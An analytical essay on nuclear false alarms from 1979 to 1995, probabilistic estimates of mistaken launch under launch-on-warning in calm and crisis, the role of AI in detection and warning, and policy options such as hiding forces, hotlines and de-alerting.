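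At 2:25 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 bomber crews received an order to start their engines. NORAD replied at 2:28 that its sensors had detected nothing, and the crews shut the engines down. At 2:31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack. At 2:49 an officer there called a higher-level conference, which triggered further precautions, including the take-off of a command aircraft in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 2:58, half an hour after NORAD's reply.

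The same fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers this time contained the alarm before it reached the higher-level conference.

A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, probably belongs to the first of those nights. He is said to have received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 missiles, and to have been a minute away from waking President Carter when another call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but that alarm came mid-morning in Washington, and a number made up of twos and zeros fits the faulty chip. If the story is true, the president's national security adviser was still receiving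 alarming numbers after the command centres had stopped believing them.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Soviet warning satellites when the system reported one American missile and then four more. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, other satellite readings matched the first, and bad weather prevented visual confirmation. The computer rated the report as highly reliable, which made Petrov suspicious because he did not think such a high rating was justified under those conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at even. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) lists the small number of missiles and the newness of the system among his reasons. He had to wait 23 minutes to be certain. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as rocket flames.

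On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. The rocket's path resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine, but within minutes the operators could see it was not heading for Russia. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, it fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch.

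| False alarm | What the system showed | Time to dismiss it | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | About 3 minutes for NORAD's first denial, 33 for the alert to end | Sensors clear, numbers erratic, screens in disagreement |
| September 1983 | 1 missile, then 5 | Minutes to judge, 23 to be certain | Too few missiles, a new system, silent ground radar |
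| January 1995 | 1 missile off Norway | Minutes | Heading away from Russia |

Accounts of the 1995 alarm differ more than accounts of the others. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age because President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rates the danger at three out of ten because Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Podvig's explanation fits what Russian officers have said, and Yeltsin had a political reason to remind the world of the briefcase.

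Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That reasoning would not have helped in the other cases. The 1979 test data imitated an all-out attack, so the number of missiles was plausible. In 1995, Russian officers had learned to fear a single missile, because one explosion at high altitude could blind their radars before the main attack. Checking the warning against a different kind of sensor was a better test, but it takes several minutes, and under launch on warning those same minutes are needed for everything else.

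### What a crisis would have changed

None of these four alarms happened during a military confrontation. U.S.-Soviet relations were bad in 1983, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm, but nobody in Moscow was expecting American missiles that night. Relations were fairly good in 1995.

During a crisis, an officer would have more reason to believe a warning on the screen. Forces would also start from a higher level of readiness, so crews who would otherwise only start their engines as a precaution might take off. Officers and crews could also have fewer innocent explanations for an alarm. The pilots at Volk Field could not assume that theirs was a drill, because their commanders had cancelled practice alerts.

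Real military activity could also appear to confirm a false report. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and early data on one of them suggested that it might land in the United States. When the chip failed, officers dismissed the attack on their screens mainly because the sensors had detected no missiles. If the exercise had taken place that same night, the sensors would have detected some. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan raises a similar possibility and adds that officers would have been more nervous if relations with Moscow had been worse.

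The other side might react to the precautions too. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers could see American forces preparing and begin to prepare their own. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

On the morning of 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD knew the report was false when no explosion followed. It is mildly encouraging that the officers did not overreact, but they had almost no time to act before the predicted impact. A report of a missile 20 minutes away would have been a harder test, because they would have had time to respond.

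A crisis can improve some safeguards. Senior officers are awake and at their posts, and a careful government can cancel tests and reconnaissance flights. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American government tried to be careful but failed to cancel a U-2 flight that strayed into Soviet airspace.

### Safeguards, or luck and good judgement

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June 1980 alarms for the US Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gave the most reassuring account of the alarms, concluding that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machines' errors. In the first half of 1980, officers held 2,159 routine conferences to evaluate ambiguous signals and another 69 about possible threats to North America. Only four reports in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference,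 and none had ever led to the highest, which would have included the president.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown likewise told Carter that there would be more false alarms but that "human safeguards" would stop them. A writer for Warrior Maven, a defence news site, relies on the senators' report to argue that talk of a near miss in 1980 is greatly exaggerated. Scholars of "high-reliability" organisations offer a more general reason for confidence. They have found that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers can run dangerous operations for years with few accidents by training constantly, keeping backup systems and letting junior staff raise problems.

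Sagan compared that view with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and too quickly for anyone to step in. Backups can make matters worse by adding more parts. Sagan expected American nuclear forces to support the optimists, but found that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Thule and the faulty chip are good examples because both involved safeguards. The bomber was there to check on a radar, and NORAD sent the test message to check its communication lines.

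Sagan also thinks that armed forces learn too little from such events, because admitting a flaw in the system would embarrass those who run it, and blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician is easier. NORAD's record is mixed. It changed the format of its test message, built a separate facility for testing software and added a display showing what it was sending to others, which it had previously been unable to see. But it made those changes after three alarms in seven months, or four counting a six-second flash of false missiles on 28 May 1980, which NORAD had started to investigate before the chip failed again.

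The absence of a nuclear war does not settle how dangerous alerts are. A system that failed in one incident out of ten would still have about an even chance of getting through seven incidents without a failure. A more informative measure is how much else would have had to go wrong in each incident for it to lead to nuclear war.

| Incident | What stopped it | What else would have had to go wrong |
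|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, 1962 | An officer or an order recalled them | A pilot finds an aircraft and mistakes it for a Soviet bomber |
| U-2, 1962 | Maultsby glided out of range | An American pilot fires a nuclear missile, or Moscow takes the U-2 for a bomber |
| B-59, 1962 | Arkhipov, and perhaps a blocked stairway | The torpedo crew carries out the order |
| Thule, 1968 | The bombs' design and the place of the crash | The bomber hits the base, and commanders assume an attack |
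| June 1980 | Sensors that saw nothing | The president believes the report and orders a launch |
| Petrov, 1983 | Petrov's judgement | The General Staff and the Soviet leader believe the report despite silent radars |

By this measure, the optimists have the better case for June 1980, because several barriers remained when the alarm ended and no one person's good sense was essential. They probably have the better case for 1995 too. The popular account of Petrov exaggerates his role, since he could not order a launch and Soviet leaders seem to have planned to wait for stronger evidence. But according to Chatham House, the General Staff may have received the satellite warning automatically, and Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

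Sagan's account of 1962 is the more convincing one. If the accounts of the Soviet submarine B-59 are right, it didn't fire a nuclear torpedo because one calm officer happened to be aboard. The incidents of that October also involved a force on high alert in a real confrontation, the situation most relevant here. The quieter alarms of later decades are better evidence of how well safeguards work when people have time to use them.

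### What newer safety devices can fix

American bombs are much safer now than those that crashed at Thule. Since the late 1970s, designers have isolated the electrical circuits that set off a weapon, so that a fire or crash should disable those circuits before a stray current can reach the detonators. Some warheads also use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. The warheads on American submarines still use the older, more sensitive kind, partly because the safer one is heavier and bulkier.

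Coded locks have reduced the danger of unauthorised launch. A pilot or captain cannot arm a locked weapon without the code, so a lock on B-59's torpedo might have made the captain's order harmless. That protection ends once the crew has the code, and pre-delegating launch authority may require giving some commanders the code in advance. Little is publicly known about the locks on Pakistani, Indian or North Korean warheads.

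People can lose track of a nuclear weapon even if it is safe and locked. In 2007, the US Air Force flew cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realising that they carried nuclear warheads.

Locks and safer explosives cannot stop a launch ordered on a false alarm, because the order would be valid. AI might help identify false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Northrop Grumman software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. AI could also compare a heat signal with those of earlier launches or look for signs of a faulty sensor.

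Those tools would have helped most in 1983, provided they had been trained to recognize sunlight on clouds. In 1995 they might have made things worse, because the Norwegian rocket did move like a missile. In 1979 and 1980, the errors arose after the sensors had collected their data, so a better reading of the sensors would not have helped. A program that compared each screen with the sensor data would have caught both errors.

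Horowitz warns that officers may trust an AI system so much that they stop looking for its mistakes. Engineers would also have to train the system on simulated attacks. Podvig adds that in 1980, officers who saw a strange number on their screens could phone NORAD and learn that no sensor had detected anything. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead, the person answering the phone might not have known how the system had reached it.

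### Measures that protect weapons and measures that only speed launch

Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines. They wrote that it helped the aircraft to survive and that many more steps had to follow before any bomber could attack. Podvig largely accepts this defense for 3 June but not for 6 June, when everyone already knew the system was producing false reports. That day, Strategic Air Command continued its alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

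The 1980 false alarms show why it matters which weapons an alert prepares. A missile cannot be recalled after launch, as a bomber can, so when missiles are ready to launch on warning, officials must catch a false alarm in the few minutes before launch. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans gave more weight to launching during an attack and officials insisted less firmly on proof that one had begun. None of the false alarms led to a launch, but an alert that only saves time risks a mistaken launch and has no benefit unless an attack is really coming.

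Most of the accidents in this record came from dispersal, airborne alert and patrols at sea. These accidents usually endangered one weapon or one crew, and a better lock or a safer explosive can reduce that risk. The same practices also gave leaders more time to decide.

Measures that protect weapons can also spread authority over their use and make communication harder. The interceptors left their bases to survive an attack, which left individual pilots relying on a telephone line. B-59 was at sea with a nuclear torpedo and poor contact with Moscow. A launcher crew that stays off the radio to avoid an AI-enabled search would be just as cut off, and if its government had also given it the codes, it could make the same mistake as Savitsky.

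## Estimating how much a higher alert adds to the risk

A state that launches on warning will fire by mistake if it has a serious false alarm, nobody dismisses the alarm in time, and its leaders then decide to launch. A simple model multiplies the three:

mistaken launches per year = serious false alarms per year × share still unresolved when time runs out × chance of launch if unresolved

As an illustration, suppose a state has two serious false alarms a year, its staff take two minutes on average to dismiss one, and its leaders would launch in response to 1 in 100 of those still unresolved when they must decide. Suppose also that checking times follow an exponential distribution, so an alarm's chance of being dismissed in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The share unresolved after t minutes is then e^(−t/2), or about 0.7% after ten minutes and 8% after five.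 The state would launch by mistake about once in 7,400 years if its leaders had ten minutes to decide, and once in 610 years if they had five.

Halving the time multiplies the risk by 12 in this example, but by much less if checking is slow. The table shows the share of alarms still unresolved.

| Time to decide | Checks average 2 minutes | Checks average 3.5 minutes | Checks average 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
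| 20 minutes | 0.005% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 6% | 19% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 24% | 43% |
| 2 minutes | 37% | 56% | 72% |

A state that plans to ride out an attack has no such deadline, so almost all of this risk comes from switching to launch on warning.

For a state that already launches on warning, though, readier crews can make a mistake less likely by leaving more time to check the warning. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985) estimated that an American president would have 14 to 18 minutes to respond to Soviet land-based missiles if carrying out the launch order took six minutes, and 17 to 21 if it took three. If checks average 3.5 minutes, the extra three minutes cut the share of alarms still unresolved when the president must decide by more than half. The extra time would help little against missiles from a nearby submarine, which would leave the president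 three minutes at most.

### What an alarm means in a crisis

Suppose, again for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of hours, or about nine times a year. If the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million, a billion hours would contain 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so any one alarm would have only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

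If the chance of attack is one in a thousand per hour, a million hours would contain the same 990 correct reports but only 999 false ones. The same alarm from the same sensor would then have about a 50% chance of being real. However, one in a thousand per hour is a very pessimistic belief, because it adds up to a 27% chance of attack over 13 days.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this kind of reasoning to the American warning system. The next table adds a second sensor that is as good as the first and whose errors are independent of it.

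| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack in calm | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no word yet from the other sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, the other sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both sensors report an attack | 50% | 99.9% |

Moving from calm to crisis has about the same effect here as an alarm from a second sensor. NORAD once treated the two similarly, according to an account by Bruce Blair quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). It gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis, one false alarm might therefore be enough to produce high confidence in an attack.

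NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis would have treated an unexplained failure as a sign of attack.

### How fear of detection acts twice

Leaders who trust their forces to survive an attack can wait when an alarm comes, and they have good reason to doubt it. If they come to believe a rival can find their submarines or launchers, they may feel they have less time to decide, and an attack will seem more plausible.

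Suppose the state in the first example enters a 30-day crisis. Its leaders now allow five minutes instead of ten to resolve an alarm, which raises the share left unresolved from 0.7% to 8%. They also become ten times as likely to believe an unresolved alarm, so the chance that they launch in response to one rises from 1% to 10%. Together these changes multiply the daily risk by about 120. The chance of a mistaken launch during the 30 days is about 1 in 740, ten times the chance in a full calm year.

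That is still slightly better than 1 in 500, the point at which launch on warning stopped making sense in the earlier example of 40 launchers. Doubling the number of false alarms would reverse the result, and no government knows these inputs to within a factor of two.

The two effects also reinforce each other. In the table above, a crisis alarm has a 50% chance of being real before the second sensor reports, and a 1% chance if that sensor then detects nothing. A leader who cannot wait for the second report has to decide while the chance is still 50%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes the general trade-off, in which a warning system can wait for more evidence but fails if its alert comes too late to act on.

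Leaders with vulnerable forces do not always rush their decisions. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document suggesting that planners expected only about 15% of their mobile launchers to survive an attack. They thought those launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, which Podvig sees as one reason Soviet forces were not under pressure to fire early. Better detection would shorten the time to decide only if it left a government with fewer surviving weapons than it thought it needed.

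### What NORAD's alarm counts imply

Marsh, then a US Navy lieutenant, used NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats, but only six alarms in the period led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. Marsh treated those six as the serious false alarms, about one a year.

If the United States launched on a warning from one kind of sensor, and the president chose to retaliate each time, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. If warnings from both satellites and radars were required, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, and Marsh calculated that the average wait would be at least 19,467 years. Both policies are forms of launch on warning, although specialists give them different names.

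The longer figure assumes peacetime and independent errors. If even one serious false alarm in 1,000 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall to about 950 years. Errors also come in bursts, since all six serious alarms occurred from 1978 to 1980, and the faulty chip of June 1980 caused more than one of them. Requiring two kinds of sensor is clearly safer than requiring one, but how much safer is much less certain than the calculation suggests.

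Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, looked at crises instead. They argued that missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack, and that both superpowers would probably feel forced to launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated about a 50% chance that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur during a lengthy crisis.

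A rough calculation shows how the chance can be so high. At NORAD's 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, two countries would have about 42 between them in a 30-day crisis. If checking each one takes 3.5 minutes on average and leaders have 15 minutes, each check has a 1.4% chance of running past the deadline, but the chance that at least one of the 42 will is 44%. At the 1977 rate of 43 threats a year, the chance of at least one late check falls to 9%.

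Marsh objected to earlier work by Sennott and Crissey that counted every such conference as a false alarm. Marsh argued that the number of conferences had risen because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the rules for calling a conference had changed. This objection is strong in peacetime, when most of these alarms were routine, but weaker in a crisis if officers start treating an unresolved routine alarm as a serious one.

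Wallace went further in an interview with Banner in *Untrustworthy PALS* (1986), saying it hardly mattered whether leaders had one, five or ten minutes, because people cannot make careful decisions that fast. This may be true of a president deciding whether to fight a nuclear war, but staff can check a sensor in that time. In June 1980, NORAD took about three minutes to report that its sensors had detected nothing.

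### Calm and crisis in one estimate

Barrett and colleagues built the most complete public model of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia. The model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can make a system fail. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers use such methods for disasters that have not yet happened, such as nuclear power accidents, but that they are much harder to apply to deterrence.

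The model uses NORAD's alarm counts for 1977 to 1983, an average checking time of one to six minutes, and zero to six crises a century, most likely two, each lasting 13 to 30 days. In the model, leaders consider launching in calm periods only if two kinds of sensor report an attack, but in a crisis one unresolved alarm may be enough. Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from these ranges.

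| When leaders might believe a false alarm | Median yearly risk | Average yearly risk | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm or crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises take up only about 14 hours of an average year but account for about half the average risk in the first row, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The calm hours carry real risk only if a leader would believe that an attack had come without a crisis before it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that officers would probably dismiss most warnings in calm periods before a leader had to decide.

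The averages also imply that a crisis would lead to a mistaken launch about 40% of the time. This seems very high, and it comes partly from an input that is close to a pure guess.

### How likely a leader is to launch

No leader is known to have faced a convincing false alarm in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treated every probability that a leader would launch, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods, they counted the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 as one case in which a leader considered launching and decided against it, and this lowered the average to 33%.

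If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached President Yeltsin, there is no such case left to count, and the formula's average goes back up to 50%. Oddly, evidence that the Russian warning system stopped an alarm at a lower level would therefore make that step in the model look more dangerous.

*What Are the Odds* (2013) defends using Bayesian methods to estimate the risk of nuclear war because classical statistics need far more data. The argument is sound, but with so little data, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption. If the model assumed a 5% chance that a leader would launch in a crisis instead of 50%, most of its crisis risk would disappear.

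Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russia's warning system and procedures work much like America's. But Soviet leaders normally planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, and they would first have responded to an alarm by issuing only a preliminary command that allowed the communication system to carry a launch order. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably still the same, despite the wording of Russia's current doctrine. If so, at least half of the estimated risk would disappear, because the model assigns false alarms equally to the two countries and gives Russia less time to resolve them.

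Better data might settle some of this, but most of it is secret. NORAD has not published its alarm counts since the mid-1980s, and Podvig describes documents on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that alarm rates from around 1980 still applied in 2013. They also assumed that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, even though more aircraft are flying and more missile units are exercising then.

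### What decades of peace and expert opinion add

The absence of a mistaken nuclear war so far rules out only the highest estimates of the annual risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one was enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an average risk above 8% a year. By 2026, after 51 years, the same test would reject anything above about 6%. But even if the risk were 2% a year, there would be about a 36% chance of going 51 years without such a war.

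Experts who estimate the danger directly give lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to the Belfer Center, the specialists' median answer was 5%, or about 0.25% a year. The median of 0.9% a year from Barrett and colleagues would add up to about 17% over the same period, even though it covers only mistaken launches by two countries and the specialists' figure covers every cause.

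The gap probably comes more from the model's high launch probabilities than from complacency among the specialists. Their answers are still opinions about something nobody has observed, and they do not show how much of the risk comes from high alert. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 routes to nuclear war, and a false alarm is only one of them. A pilot study described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) used disagreement among experts and forecasters as a sign of how uncertain such forecasts are.

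### What the models can rank

The models are more useful for comparing changes in alert than for measuring the total risk. Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack greatly reduces the risk under almost any assumptions, provided that the two sensors rarely fail together. More time to decide also helps, most of all in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their submarines far enough away that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the version of the model where only crises are dangerous, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%.

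Some of the other comparisons follow directly from the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping both countries' forces at a lower alert level half the time would roughly halve the risk, but they assumed that a state at the lower level would never launch on a false alarm. They also had to assume that neither side could tell when the other had lowered its alert. AI-enabled surveillance would make that secrecy harder to guarantee.

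None of these models estimates how much fear of AI-enabled detection would shorten decisions or make an attack seem likelier. They also cover only American and Russian warning systems, which had been running for decades. If China or India adopted launch on warning, it would rely on newer systems and crews with less experience of false alarms.

The models also leave out most of what makes dispersal dangerous, because they count only risks that begin with a false alarm. Sending every launcher into the field would add nothing to their estimates, even though a launcher could crash or a crew could launch without authorisation. Wallace told Banner that commanders unlock their weapons in a crisis, and thought one of them might use a nuclear weapon within days. That was a guess about NATO forces in the 1980s, and nobody has published comparable estimates for mobile missile crews today.

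Governments could improve the false-alarm estimates without revealing how their sensors work. For example, if NORAD published how long each serious alarm lasted, researchers could count how many would have outlasted a five-minute deadline instead of assuming that the durations follow an exponential distribution.

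## Ways to reduce the danger and their costs

A government that fears its hidden missiles could be found can start by hiding them better, which it can do without other states' agreement. If some fear remains, it can choose crisis measures that protect its weapons without readying them for launch, and it can give its leaders more time to check a warning before deciding whether to fire. Several of these measures have the fewest drawbacks for states already confident that their forces would survive an attack.

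### Hiding better

Making a submarine 6 decibels quieter would more than cancel a 3-decibel gain from AI sonar. Navies can rarely quiet a boat that much once it is in service, because most of its quietness comes from the design of the hull and machinery. A captain can make less noise by going slower, but then the boat takes longer to leave the waters where it is easiest to find.

Sending more submarines to sea is also slow and expensive. Britain needs four boats to keep one on patrol, and it budgeted £31 billion to replace them. The benefit of a second patrol depends on whether a rival could find both boats by the same method. If a rival has a 20% chance of finding each boat and the chances are independent, a second boat cuts the chance of losing the whole patrolling force from 20% to 4%. If one method would find both, the chance stays at 20%. In that case, a few mobile missiles on land would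 help more than a second boat, though they would be hard to hide in a small, crowded country.

Decoys are cheaper, but a rival counting launchers by satellite may count the decoys too. A state that puts out 160 decoys to protect 40 launchers could look as if it had 200, and the rival might build more missiles in response. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, eased a similar problem by letting each side ask the other to bring mobile launchers into the open for satellites to photograph. A state could show its real launchers this way in peacetime and bring out its decoys only in a crisis.

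In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller also considers defending hidden forces directly, with interceptors, electronic countermeasures or interference in the rival's command systems. She concedes that no defence can stop every attack and that at best some of the hidden weapons would survive. Interfering with command systems has a worse drawback, because a government whose command network fails in a crisis will probably suspect that an attack has begun.

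### Promising not to hunt submarines

Gottemoeller also proposes that states agree to declare second-strike forces off limits as targets, exchange information about them, or limit the technologies and weapons that threaten them.

A rival cannot verify a promise not to target something. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but both could restore the old targets within minutes. Gottemoeller suggests backing such a promise with limits that each side could verify.

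The most direct limit would keep attack submarines and patrol aircraft out of the waters where a rival's missile submarines shelter. In 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed restricting naval activity in northern seas, but NATO showed little interest. A milder rule would allow attack submarines anywhere but forbid them from following missile submarines in peacetime.

A ban on entering certain zones would be hard to verify for submarines, because satellites can see ships and aircraft but not submerged boats. If the defender had a 30% chance of noticing each intrusion, it would miss five in a row only 17% of the time. That might discourage cheating if all submarines were equally easy to detect, but the defender would mostly notice the noisy ones, and the quiet ones are best able to follow a missile submarine. Accusing the intruder would also reveal what the defender's sensors can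 hear. A ban on following missile submarines would be even harder to verify, because the followers a crew notices are usually the less skilled ones. A navy could also secretly break a promise not to use AI on its sonar recordings, since it could analyze them in an office on land.

Even a verifiable limit would require navies to give up capabilities they want for other reasons. Navies use the same hydrophones, aircraft and submarines to look for missile submarines and for the attack submarines that threaten convoys and aircraft carriers. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would need to find Chinese attack submarines in some of the waters that China's missile submarines use, and it might have to follow a submarine for a while before knowing which kind it was.

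A navy that can follow only part of a rival's missile submarine fleet still has reason for restraint. If it can follow two submarines out of six, it can't disarm the rival, because the other four would retaliate. But the rival doesn't know how many are being followed and may fear for all six. The navy could stop following missile submarines in peacetime while keeping the boats and sensors it needs for war. Supporters of damage limitation would object that sinking two submarines could save several cities. Washington would also want more in return than a Chinese promise not to follow American missile submarines, since it would gain little from that promise.

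Su and colleagues expect states to resist bans on useful equipment, so they suggest rules about behaviour instead. They would model these rules on two agreements between Washington and Moscow, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities, and build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea that China has also joined. Their examples of provocative activities include a 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States tried out AI for tracking Chinese submarines. The existing rules work mostly for ships and aircraft that can see each other. Two submerged crews can't signal their intentions without giving away their positions, so new rules would suit surface drones better than submarines.

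Limits on the weapons that would attack a mobile launcher may be easier to verify than limits on tracking it, because satellites can photograph missile bases. Tracking is far more dangerous when a rival's missiles are within ten minutes' flight of the launcher. Until 2019 a treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined it and has built much of its missile force in that range, so a similar treaty that included China would require it to give up far more missiles than the United States.

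Past treaties forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Gottemoeller suggests extending this protection to the new sensor networks. That would help states verify an agreement, but it could also outlaw the jammers that China is probably developing to hide its launchers from radar satellites.

States would give up less by talking about detection than by limiting it. Gottemoeller thinks a frank discussion with Russian and Chinese leaders could be the best way to prevent instability, and Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find most destabilising. Each side could learn which of its own activities frighten the other most, though neither would learn much about the other's ability to track submarines, since every navy would deny having it. But a state that says honestly what it fears would also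 be pointing to one of its own weaknesses.

### Protecting weapons without readying them

A state that routinely keeps 15 of its 40 launchers on patrol doesn't have to begin a crisis by emptying its garrisons, and its rival would already be used to seeing launchers on the road. The state in the earlier example needed 10 missiles to deter its rival, and it would still have 10 if an attack destroyed every garrison and a third of the launchers in the field. But routine patrols also cause more wear and more road accidents, and they give a rival more chances to learn the crews' habits.

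A state that stores its warheads separately also has to decide when to join them to its missiles. It could send both out in separate convoys to tunnels a short drive apart, where they would be hard to destroy but would still take time to assemble. Or it could send out complete missiles and keep the arming codes at headquarters. That stops a unit from firing on its own, but leaves the missiles useless if an attack destroys the headquarters. Governments can reduce this problem without giving field commanders the codes by building backup headquarters and naming successors who can give a valid order.

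START I allowed either side to disperse its mobile launchers in a crisis to protect them, but required it to notify the other. Such a notice need not help an attacker, because it can give the time and reason for the move without the destination. A state about to strike first would send the same notice, so the notice is more believable if the state also holds off on something an attacker would need to do, such as loading its bombers.

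Advance notice of missile tests is more common. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead. China told the United States beforehand about its 2024 test over the Pacific, though no standing agreement required it to. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but that agreement did not cover the cruise missile India fired by accident in 2022. A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators.

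A hotline lets governments ask each other about unannounced events. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and added a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts describe one such incident, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the government that owns the network has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked it.

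A hotline call may go unanswered in the few minutes available. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it had fired a missile into Pakistan. Even a prompt denial offers little reassurance by itself, because an attacker would also deny attacking. A useful answer includes something the other side can check, such as where a rocket will land.

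### Taking away the deadline

A government can give up launch on warning on its own, and doing so would remove most of its risk of launching on a false alarm. The United States might then lose its 400 silo missiles in an attack. It would still have about 970 ready warheads on submarine missiles, although some of the submarines would be in port. Leaders who trust the submarines to survive can accept that risk. If they came to think a rival could find the submarines, they would see the silo missiles as their last reliable weapons and be much less willing to wait before launching them.

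Outsiders could not verify such a decision, because the missiles, crews and sensors would look the same as before. The decision would still prevent mistakes by the state that made it, even if its rival did not believe it.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A sole-purpose agreement would do little to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm, because a leader who wrongly believed that nuclear missiles were on their way could launch without violating the agreement.

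A state that wants to keep the option of launching on warning can still lengthen the time leaders have to decide. It can improve communications so that a launch order takes less time to carry out, or keep its missile submarines farther from its rival's coast and ask the rival to do the same.

Taking weapons off alert adds a physical delay between an order and a launch. Crews can store warheads apart from the missiles, or remove parts that a missile needs to fly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty, and a week or so later Gorbachev announced that about 500 Soviet missiles would come off alert. The American missiles were already due for scrapping, which made the step easy.

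Removing the warheads from half of the 400 silo missiles would halve the number that could be in an accident, but launching the other 200 on a false alarm would be almost as disastrous as launching all 400. Removing all the warheads would prevent such a launch, but countries might race to put them back in a crisis. Inspectors could check that a silo missile has no warhead, but they couldn't check the missiles on a submarine on patrol.

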